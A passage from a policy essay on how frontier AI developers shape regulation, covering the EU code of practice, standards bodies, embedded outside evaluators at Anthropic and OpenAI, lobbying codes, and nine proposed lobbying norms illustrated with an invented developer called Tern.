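The best reply to Yew and Judge is that somebody has to try a safeguard before a legislature can sensibly require it. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent. The US began requiring belts in new cars in 1968. If Volvo had waited for the law, lawmakers would have had less evidence that the belt worked.

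But the law can also require more than companies already do. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90% within a few years, which none of them yet knew how to do. The deadlines slipped, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. Congress could set that target because inspectors knew how to measure exhaust. For AI, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might escape human control, and that developers may simply be training their models to do well on the benchmarks.

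So lawmakers have good reason to borrow developers' practices for now, but much less reason to treat those practices as the most they could require. A useful way to test Yew and Judge's suspicion is to see whether a company presents its safeguard as a starting point for binding rules or as a reason not to have any.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. They were mostly academics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Almost 1,000 people from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments signed up to comment. The chairs produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

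Developers attended separate workshops with the chairs, while other participants were mostly limited to written comments and large online meetings. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that civil society groups at these meetings had to submit questions through an app and upvote one another's questions with emojis. The Commission had some reason to hear developers separately, because they would have to follow the code and knew which tests were practical. But a campaign group can't correct a developer's claim about what is practical if it wasn't at the meeting where the claim was made.

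Some changes between drafts favoured the developers. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. The third moved it to a list of risks that signatories might consider, leaving four compulsory ones: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The final code kept those four but required signatories to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. The drafts don't show who persuaded the chairs. Companies had lobbied for a lighter code, the US government had objected to the draft code, and some safety researchers thought it should concentrate on catastrophes.

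Developers didn't get everything they wanted. Under the final code, a signatory must normally have independent outside evaluators test a model that carries systemic risk. The signatory may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The code goes further than SB 53, which only requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors.

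Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Commission spent the first year helping signatories comply. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code is still voluntary, but a company that hasn't signed it, such as Meta, must show some other way of meeting the Act. Officials who have watched Meta's competitors run a particular test for a year will probably ask why Meta can't, so the signatories' practices can affect Meta too.

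### Who sits on the standards committees

For AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices, the Act relies on technical standards instead of a code. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them at the Commission's request. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to have obeyed the corresponding part of the law, so the engineers who draft the standard are in effect writing the law's details.

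*Bias Baked In* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2025) found that 55% of the main AI committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. A committee writing rules for software needs people who build software, so this majority doesn't prove that the standard is skewed. But the work takes years of meetings. A large company can pay an engineer to attend them all, and few charities can afford to do the same.

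Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, call the result a "democratic deficit". For instance, deciding how often a hiring system may wrongly reject someone requires weighing an employer's savings against an applicant's lost chance, and engineers have no special authority to make that judgment. Hadfield and Clark want governments to set the outcomes and license private regulators to work out the methods. Developers would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be one of the customers. Bullock's warning about auditors competing to cause the least trouble also applies to these regulators.

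### An experiment with paid auditors

Economists have tested what happens when someone other than the company chooses and pays the auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to hire private auditors each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment covering 473 factories, on which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator.

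About half of the factories kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the true figure, based on the repeat measurements, was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the legal limit, where a person inventing a number would naturally put it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly where the factory wasn't paying them, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

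Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old system, mostly because the dirtiest factories cut their emissions. This is the most encouraging result, since an accurate audit protects people only if the company then changes its behavior.

An invented AI example shows why it helps to combine central payment with repeat checks. An auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for three more years. If a harsh report makes losing it 50 percentage points more likely, honesty costs the auditor $1.5 million in expected fees. If repeat checks catch one false report in ten, the penalty for lying has to exceed

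$1.5 million ÷ 0.1 = $15 million

before honesty pays. When a public body assigns and pays the auditor, a harsh report costs the auditor nothing, and a small penalty will do.

The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because the factories got all of them together. It also depended on a measurement that a second engineer could repeat with the same equipment. An AI auditor can similarly check whether a company ran the tests it promised. The claim that a model is safe is harder to audit, because two honest evaluators can disagree about the same results. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors to assign, whereas only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model.

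### The terms developers offered in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside evaluators work inside the company, on terms the companies negotiated themselves. The leaked Anthropic bill would have let evaluators register without a licence, so these arrangements are also a guide to what a weak law would produce.

In September Dario Amodei promised evaluators "employee-like access" at Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, named METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, as the first team to get this access at Anthropic. Six METR staff received company equipment and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their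 findings. It can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, but it decides what belongs in those categories.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations a month later. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, published their terms in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Tools similar to those of the company's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
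| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What the company may redact | Sensitive information in agreed categories | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| A further restriction | The company decides what falls in the categories | Staff conversations need formal confirmation or independent proof before publication | No published results on models used only inside the company |

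The terms for Apollo Research come from its posts quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can also ask evaluators to delay publication. A delay can be sensible if a report describes a security hole that engineers need time to fix. But it can also postpone a finding until after a vote it might have affected, so any delay should have a fixed limit.

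OpenAI's terms give evaluators less access than Altman promised. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to its staff. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

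The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most to a legislator, because nobody else can test those models. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That may help OpenAI correct a problem, but it doesn't help anyone outside the company writing a rule about internal use.

Anthropic also withheld a great deal from the public under its looser terms. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to the study, METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, but withholding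 the information also protects Anthropic from competitors. METR was allowed to say which important evidence was missing, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

METR used its freedom to disagree. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models covered had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The terms had also improved since September, when Anthropic could still review and edit METR's summary of its tests on another model, as METR (2026) disclosed at the time.

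The main problem in these arrangements is that evaluators need the developer's permission, even when they don't need its money. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study beyond free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and Transluce is taking only computing costs and equipment from OpenAI. Funders committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to work unpaid. But OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides on every request for more access.

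*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't be a real check because Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. Gyges also points to friendships between METR's staff and people at AI companies, which METR disclosed. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't ask them to leave if it dislikes their conclusions. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators. Its most valuable suggestion would be for someone other than Anthropic to appoint them.

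### Boeing's approved inspectors

Aviation shows how checks can fail even when a regulator has legal power. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. Boeing paid its employees who did this work, but they acted on the agency's behalf. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that taking the work back across the industry would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

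Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know did not know about the change. In 2016, Boeing had surveyed its employees who represented the FAA, and 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the agency. By then, Congress had tightened the system that lets company employees represent the FAA and had given the agency more say over who could do so.

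The FAA had delegated because the company had the engineers, which is also why AI officials rely on developers. The danger grew when the agency no longer knew enough to notice what the company hadn't told it. An AI regulator that relies on borrowed tests and staff could be in that position from its first day.

The comparison with aviation fails in two ways. METR's staff are freer than Boeing's inspectors were, because they don't work for Anthropic and can publish their disagreements. But a private evaluator can't stop a model from being released, whereas the FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft. The FAA also had decades of accident records and settled engineering standards to judge an aircraft by, while a private evaluator has little agreed science to rely on. Delegation went wrong in aviation even though the regulator had advantages that AI officials still lack.

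### What a company owes when its habits may become law

A safety policy starts as a company's promise about its own conduct. Once legislators copy it, other companies may have to follow choices that the first company made for its own convenience. Readers of a statute can't tell from a number alone whether it was chosen because it was safe or because the tests were cheap. The company should therefore publish its reasons for each threshold and say which thresholds are based on evidence, which are guesses, and which depend on what it could afford.

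A developer should also tell lawmakers what its practice fails to cover, because it knows about the gaps before anyone else does. If it tests for biological weapons but hasn't found a good way to test for loss of control, a law modelled on its policy will probably have the same gap. The duty to explain a change of position also applies when a developer weakens a policy that a legislature is using as a model, since legislators may otherwise copy a promise the developer has already found too hard to keep.

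Developers' employees can bring useful knowledge to the committees that write codes and standards. They should say whose interests they represent, and their company should put its technical claims in writing where the other participants can answer them. If a workshop must be private to protect a secret, the company can still publish a summary of what it asked for.

A developer's duty concerning evaluators is the most demanding because it requires giving up control. The developer should support a system in which a public body assigns evaluators, pays them from a fund that all large developers finance, and has some of their work repeated. Until such a system exists, the developer can sign agreements that bar it from cancelling over an unwelcome finding, and let a third party decide disputed redactions. It can do all of this without a new law, and a legislature could copy the precedent as easily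 as it could copy any other company practice.

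## Norms for developers' policy work

A developer that wants to lobby responsibly can start from existing codes, which investors, academics and international bodies wrote for companies in general. Most are about disclosure. They include less on what a company owes a lawmaker who depends on it for facts, so a code for frontier developers has to cover this more fully.

### What existing codes ask for

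The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 member countries, mostly rich democracies. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying* (2024) asks governments to publish who lobbies whom, on what subject and for what purpose, along with any documents the lobbyists hand over. It also asks them to keep a public "footprint" of each decision, showing who tried to influence it and what they submitted. If Congress had done this, Anthropic's draft bill would have become public without a leak. But the recommendation doesn't bind governments, and it only "encourages" companies to follow it. CEP Magazine (2024) reported that only 17 of the 38 members defined lobbying in their rules, and only eight of those required public disclosure of the legislation lobbyists were targeting.

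*The Responsible Lobbying Framework* (2020), by the British consultancy Carnstone, applies the same standards to companies and campaign groups. Under the framework, both should publish the materials they give officials, except commercially sensitive ones, and commission audits of their disclosures. They should also avoid political donations if they can, and not spend so much on lobbying that they crowd out other interests. Disclosures are required at least once a year, which is too slow for AI law. The contest over the liability bill that OpenAI backed in Illinois lasted less than four months, so an annual report could have come out after it was over.

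The University of Michigan's Erb Institute worked with business leaders on a set of principles for American companies. The text, set out in *The Erb Principles for Corporate Political Responsibility* (Lyon and Doty, 2023), comes closest to a duty of candour. Under the principles, companies should provide elected representatives with "timely, accurate information and expertise" so that policymaking is fully informed. This arguably covers bad test results, since policymakers can't be fully informed without them, but the principles don't mention them. The first five supporters, listed in *Corporate Political Activity Decision-Making Framework* (Morrison, 2023), included IBM and Danone North America but no frontier developers.

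Investors went further on climate lobbying. In 2022 they launched a standard with 14 indicators, which *Leading Lobbying Practices to Drive 1.5°C Policy Action* (Hodgson and Rembert, 2022) sets out. Under the standard, a company should align all its lobbying with the goals of the Paris Agreement, make its board responsible, publish a yearly review and deal with trade associations that oppose those goals. It should also lobby actively for policies that would achieve them. The standard can require this because governments have agreed on a temperature target. They have no comparable agreement on how much risk from AI is acceptable, so an AI code can require a company to be consistent and honest but can't yet specify which bills it should support.

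Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns shares in thousands of companies, has published its expectations for corporate lobbying. Smith Ihenacho and Genasci, who work for the fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, call obeying lobbying law "a necessary, but not sufficient, criterion" for responsible conduct. They want companies to report their positions, activities and spending everywhere they operate. They also reject the excuse that a company joined a trade association for some other reason, because its membership still strengthens the association's voice on policy.

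| Code | Who should act | Papers given to officials | Election money | Allied groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | Governments | Governments publish them | Disclose | Disclose funding and membership |
| Responsible Lobbying Framework | Companies and campaign groups | Publish, except commercial secrets | Best avoided, otherwise disclose | Seek agreement, or withdraw support |
| Erb Principles | Companies in the US | Publish positions and goals | Disclose | Disclose spending and address conflicts |
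| Climate lobbying standard | Companies | Publish a yearly review | Not a main subject | Disclose fees and roles, and address conflicts |
| Norges Bank's expectations | Companies the fund invests in | Publish positions and activities | Disclose | Address conflicts, and perhaps leave |

None of these codes is complete. The Good Lobby, a nonprofit that campaigns for fairer lobbying, compared 26 standards and rating systems. Its *OECD Principles for Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying* (2023) reports a top score of 117 out of 200, with the OECD's earlier principles third at 103.

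### Do codes change what companies do?

The best evidence concerns disclosure. *Proxies for Politics* (Fisch and Robertson 2026) examines every shareholder proposal between 2014 and 2023 that asked an S&P 500 company to disclose more about its political activity. Average annual support ranged from 23% to 38%, and shareholders withdrew many proposals after the company agreed to at least part of what they wanted. Companies that received proposals linked to the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that scores political disclosure, tended to score better in later years.

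Fisch and Robertson say they can't show causation. These proposals went mostly to companies that disclosed less than their peers, and some of those companies would probably have improved without any pressure, just as students with unusually bad marks often do better on the next test. The study measured disclosure, and a company can disclose its lobbying in detail without changing what it lobbies for.

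The record on conduct itself is worse. *CSR Needs CPR* (Lyon, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) describes how the heads of Dow Chemical and Corning signed an open letter urging the United States to stay in the Paris Agreement while their companies supported a lobbying group that wanted the country to leave. Nine months after the investors' climate standard appeared, *Lobbying as if it mattered* (Zinnbauer, 2022) found that expectations of companies were rising but that their conduct had not changed on a sufficient scale.

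### What developers publish about their own lobbying

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI stated that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates and had no political committee funded by its employees. It promised to be open about any change and wrote, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". The company was responding to questions about Leading the Future, the super PAC network that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to finance.

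Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* pointed out that the statement didn't mention that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had advised on setting up the network. A month before the statement, the director of Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, told Transformer that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company gave any money. The director may have been speaking loosely about Brockman's gift, and federal filings can't settle the matter because this kind of nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors.

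Anthropic has published its policy framework and announced its gifts to Public First Action. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that the company also formed a committee, AnthroPAC, to which employees can each give up to $5,000 a year to fund donations to candidates. In a 2025 statement, Amodei claimed a "track record of communicating frequently and transparently about our positions".

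His post of December 2026 showed how much those communications had left out. According to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), he wrote that he had called California's governor about SB 1047, and that the company had pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He said that for every opinion article he published in a major newspaper, many similar efforts behind the scenes took just as much of his time. The post drew nearly 1.9 million views and a lot of criticism, including from people who asked why the head of a private company was designing American law. He would have avoided most of that by saying nothing, but the information would have been more useful to voters in those states while the bills were still pending.

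Google, Meta and Microsoft publish lists of the trade associations they belong to, as many large public companies do. These lists don't show what the associations used their members' money to ask for. No frontier developer is known to publish everything it gives to lawmakers.

### Nine proposed norms

The norms proposed below draw on the codes above but are stricter about evidence and legislative text, because lawmakers depend on frontier developers for both.

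| A developer should | How an outsider could check | Contested? |
|---|---|---|
| Supply adverse evidence with every proposal | An independent evaluator compares the proposal with the company's test records | Yes |
| Take the same position in private as in public | Officials compare what they received with what the company published | Partly |
| Publish draft text and amendments within five working days, and before any vote | Anyone compares the dates and wording with the bill's | Partly |
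| State what it stands to gain or lose | Analysts compare the estimate with what the company tells investors | Little |
| Offer options, and leave judgements such as acceptable risk to lawmakers | Supporters of each option say whether the company described it fairly | Yes |
| Answer for the groups it funds or helped to create | Reporters compare its list with the groups' own filings and statements | Yes, for executives' own money |
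| Limit hiring from its overseers | Anyone reads a public list of hires, with their old roles and start dates | Partly |
| Stay out of elections, or disclose its election money in full | Recipients publish their donors and budgets | Yes, strongly |
| Support independent expertise without conditions | Anyone reads the grant agreements | Little |

Disclosing adverse evidence comes first because a legislator can interpret a developer's silence only if she knows the developer would have disclosed any such evidence it had. The disadvantage for the company is that opponents will quote its own tests against it. Even in trials, where neither side is expected to make the other's case, courts let each side demand documents from the other, and American prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the defendant. Legislators rarely use such powers while drafting a bill, and a developer, like a prosecutor,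 often holds evidence that nobody else can collect. Employees could help enforce this norm. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a policy protecting staff who raise concerns about safety, the law or breaches of company policy. If honesty with legislators were a company policy, the same protection should cover someone who reported a misleading briefing.

A norm of saying the same thing in private and in public lets citizens debate what a company is actually asking for. It also makes bargaining harder, since a company that announces the weakest bill it would accept will probably get that bill. A reasonable version would let a company keep its fallback position private during negotiations, as long as it never asks privately for something it opposes publicly. The company should publish what it accepted once negotiations end.

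Prompt publication would also let opponents and neutral experts read the text, which is the most important part of the drafting test. Some offices may stop asking for help if they know the answer will become public, and that would be a real loss for a legislator with a small staff. The company can make this less likely by leaving out the office's name, and the five days before publication give her time to read the text before her opponents do.

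A lawmaker who knows a company's commercial stake in a clause can correct for the company's bias. If the company tells her that the clause would cost it $2 million a year and its nearest rival $10 million, she can see why the company might like it. Such estimates depend on assumptions the company chooses and may reveal information to rivals, but she mainly needs to know whether the clause helps or hurts the company, and roughly how much.

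The case for offering several options is that a developer may know how likely a disaster is but has no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Preparing them takes staff time and weakens the developer's advocacy. A company could also rig the list. If it wants a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, it can offer 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ as the alternatives so that its preferred option looks moderate. Asking supporters of the other options to check the list would catch crude versions of this. The company may still recommend one option if it labels it as a recommendation.

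Companies should answer for allied groups because otherwise they can praise a bill while paying someone else to fight it. Leaving a trade association can mean losing its help on other issues, such as tax or trade. Hodgson and Rembert found that, for this reason, almost every company investors spoke to had stayed in at least one association that opposed its climate goals. A company in that position can stay and publish its disagreement, but it should also explain how it tried to change the association's view.

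A company's obligations are less clear when the money belongs to an executive. Under the Erb Principles, political activity that uses company resources should reflect the company's views, not an individual manager's, and OpenAI draws a similar line between itself and its staff. Its employees don't all agree with Brockman. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven of them gave more than $215,000 to a super PAC that supporters of tighter safety rules created partly to counter Leading the Future. OpenAI can't reasonably be held responsible for both sides, but it is fair to ask the company which of a group's main positions it shares and what help its own policy staff gave. For Leading the Future, OpenAI would have needed to describe Lehane's role in the June statement.

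A developer should follow cooling-off rules when hiring from government, even where the law doesn't require them. The company will lose some good candidates to rivals, but the main objection is that strict limits could discourage engineers from working in government, so the rules should be lighter for technical jobs.

The norm on election money is the most disputed. Carnstone's framework treats donations as best avoided, and the Erb Institute's taskforce suggested banning election spending from company funds as one of three possible first steps. Smith Ihenacho and Genasci take no position on whether a company's values must match those of the candidates it supports. The main objection to abstaining is Anthropic's argument for a counterweight. A company that relies on this argument should disclose enough for outsiders to judge it, including the recipient's budget and other donors.

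Independent experts give legislators an alternative to relying on developers for advice, and a company that funds them may be funding its future critics. Even an unconditional gift can make recipients cautious about criticizing the donor if they hope for another. Developers could reduce this risk by paying several years of funding in advance into a common fund and letting people outside the industry choose the recipients. The norm of supporting independent expertise also implies that developers shouldn't use lawsuits to wear down experts who disagree with them.

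### From a request to a published file

Suppose a state representative writing a bill on AI incidents asks Tern, an invented frontier developer, how quickly companies could report them. Tern would prefer a 15-day deadline.

On the first day, Tern's policy team records her question and asks whether she minds being named. She prefers not to be named until she introduces the bill. The team then asks the company's security engineers for their records instead of answering from memory. Over the past two years, Tern opened 100 investigations, 40 of which found real incidents. In six of those 40, the attackers were also targeting other organisations, which an early warning could have helped.

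By the sixth day the engineers have worked out what would have happened under three deadlines.

| Deadline | Warnings in time to help others (of 6) | False alarms sent to the state | Yearly cost to Tern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 5 | 45 | $5 million |
| 72 hours | 4 | 12 | $2 million |
| 15 days | 1 | 2 | $0.3 million |

Shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have cost Tern an extra $3.4 million over the two years and produced three more useful warnings and ten more false alarms. Going to 24 hours would have cost another $6 million and produced one more useful warning and 33 more false alarms. Tern can report these figures, but it can't tell the representative how many false alarms a warning is worth, because that depends partly on how many staff the state has available to read the reports and how much harm she is willing to risk.

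The engineers also find that Tern's contracts already require it to notify its largest customers within 72 hours, so telling the representative that such a deadline is impractical would be misleading. In its answer, Tern must mention the contracts and disclose that a trade association it belongs to opposes any deadline, and that Tern disagrees with the association.

A senior executive reads the whole answer and signs it. On the eighth day Tern sends it to the representative, with draft wording for all three deadlines and a clearly marked recommendation of 15 days. Five working days later Tern publishes the file without her name or the details of how the attacks worked, and says what kind of information it removed.

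An outside evaluator then picks 20 of the 100 investigations at random and compares them with the file. If Tern had misreported five of the 100, this check would have a 68% chance of finding at least one of them. A hospital association reads the file and notices that the only attack requiring a 24-hour warning was on hospitals. It suggests a shorter deadline just for attacks on hospitals. The representative chooses 24 hours for those attacks and 72 hours for all others.

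Tern dislikes the hospital clause, so it proposes an amendment limiting the clause to confirmed attacks and publishes that text too. When the bill passes without the amendment, the company adds a last page to the file listing what it asked for, what it got and which of its figures other people corrected. Readers can see that Tern lost the argument over the deadline on evidence it had supplied.

### Why a scrupulous company may lose

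Tern's rival might not follow the same norms. Suppose two developers want different versions of a clause, and each would gain $100 million from getting its own version. If both follow the norms, each has an even chance, worth $50 million. If only one breaks them, perhaps by hiding a bad test result, its chance rises to 70% and the other's falls to 30%. If both break them, the chances are even again, but each wastes $15 million fighting the other. The payoffs, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

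| | Rival follows the norms | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Tern follows the norms | Tern 50, rival 50 | Tern 30, rival 70 |
| Tern cuts corners | Tern 70, rival 30 | Tern 35, rival 35 |

Tern earns more by cutting corners whatever its rival does: 70 instead of 50 if the rival behaves well, and 35 instead of 30 if the rival cuts corners too. The same is true of the rival, so both cut corners and earn 35 each, when they could have earned 50 each by behaving well. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table also leaves out the public, which gets a law based on worse information.

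A company gains $20 million by cheating when its rival is honest, but only $5 million when its rival already cheats. Remedies should therefore focus on making the first breach unprofitable.

A legislator can do some of this alone by announcing that she will publish whatever companies send her and give little weight to claims they won't let others check. Suppose this gives an honest company a 60% chance of prevailing over one that cuts corners. Honesty is then the better choice whatever the rival does, scoring 50 rather than 40 against an honest rival and 60 rather than 35 against one that cuts corners. But the announcement works only if she has other sources of help, because a legislator who can't write the bill without the company can't easily reject its text.

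### Pledges, boards, investors and law

Developers could promise one another to follow the norms. A promise can hold if the same companies meet in one legislature after another and a breach ends the cooperation for good. Suppose each company values a payoff in the next round at a fraction d of the same payoff now. Honesty gives it 50 in every round. Cheating gives 70 once and then 35 in every round after that, so honesty is better when

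50/(1 − d) ≥ 70 + 35d/(1 − d),

which means that d must be at least 20/35, or 0.57. If the rival notices only one breach in four, d has to reach 0.84. Prompt publication makes breaches easier to notice and so makes the other promises easier to keep.

Developers will have the least reason to keep a pledge when the most important laws are being decided. A federal law that overrides state laws could settle the rules for years, and a company that expects no further negotiations has little future cooperation to lose by breaking its pledge. A developer could also refuse to join, as Meta did with the EU's code of practice. The pledge could take effect only once most of the large developers have signed, so that none has to go first. It could also let signatories suspend their promise on election spending if an outsider spends heavily, while still holding them to their promises on honesty.

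A company could require a named executive to sign every legislative text and its directors to review its positions and political spending. This would catch mistakes like the draft bill that Anthropic sent to Congress without its chief executive reading it. It wouldn't change the payoffs in the table, so directors who wanted the extra $20 million could still approve the breach, but they could no longer say they hadn't known about it.

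A fund with equal stakes in Tern and its rival gains nothing when one beats the other, because their combined payoff is 100 whether they split it 70–30 or 50–50. It loses when both cut corners, because the combined payoff falls to 70. Norway's fund similarly argues that lobbying for special advantages hurts an investor who owns a share of the whole market.

Investors can get results without winning a vote. Hodgson and Rembert report that only four of more than 20 resolutions on climate lobbying in the United States and Canada in 2022 went to a vote, because the other companies promised progress first. But Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, found that by 2025 both companies and investors had dropped or scaled back many environmental and social commitments. Shareholders may also favor secret influence if it is profitable. Lyon and colleagues note that the share prices of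 91 companies rose when the *New York Times* named them as donors to a dark money group.

Ownership limits investor pressure further. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta, so a proposal he opposed would show only 30% support even if it won three-quarters of the other votes. OpenAI and Anthropic raised their money privately, and their outside shareholders have had no comparable public vote. Employees may have more leverage at those companies, since developers compete hard for them. According to Transformer, OpenAI's staff pressed Lehane about Leading the Future at a tense meeting in May 2026, and the company's statement followed within weeks. In the same period, OpenAI dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill, which employees had complained about, and endorsed the stronger audit bill. The timing suggests that staff made a difference, though the company was also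 facing outside criticism.

Only law can bind a company that ignores its rivals, investors and staff. Lyon and colleagues make this point about environmental codes, which reward the leaders but can't force the laggards to follow. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million. To outweigh the $20 million gain from a breach, a penalty would have to be above $80 million if officials catch one breach in four, or above $25 million if they catch four in five.

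Only some of these norms would make good laws. A statute can require companies to attach any legislative text to their lobbying reports, name the groups they fund and disclose election money given through nonprofits. Courts in the United States have generally accepted disclosure rules more readily than limits on political spending. *Corporate Political Responsibility* (Zinnbauer, 2022) recommends mandatory reporting for private companies as well as public ones, which would matter for OpenAI and Anthropic. Climate policy offers precedents. InfluenceMap's *Policy Engagement And Climate Disclosure Regulations* reports that six of the seven disclosure regimes Oxford researchers examined explicitly require companies to disclose lobbying. By contrast, a court would struggle to decide whether a company had offered a legislator a fair set of options, and a law that let officials punish unfair advice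 could deter people from giving any.

Developers would lobby over any law that regulates lobbying, and a heavy reporting duty could hurt a three-person nonprofit far more than Google. The law could exempt small groups from audits and spending reports but still require them to publish any bill they draft, which costs almost nothing.

Until such a law exists, a company has to decide what it owes the public while its rivals behave worse. It may reasonably make its restraint on election spending depend on theirs, because the argument for a counterweight depends on how much the other side spends. But a rival's deception doesn't excuse Tern's own, because a legislator who has already heard one misleading account is worse off if she hears two. Tern can publish its file, tell her what the rival left out and ask her to check both accounts, though it may still lose the clause.
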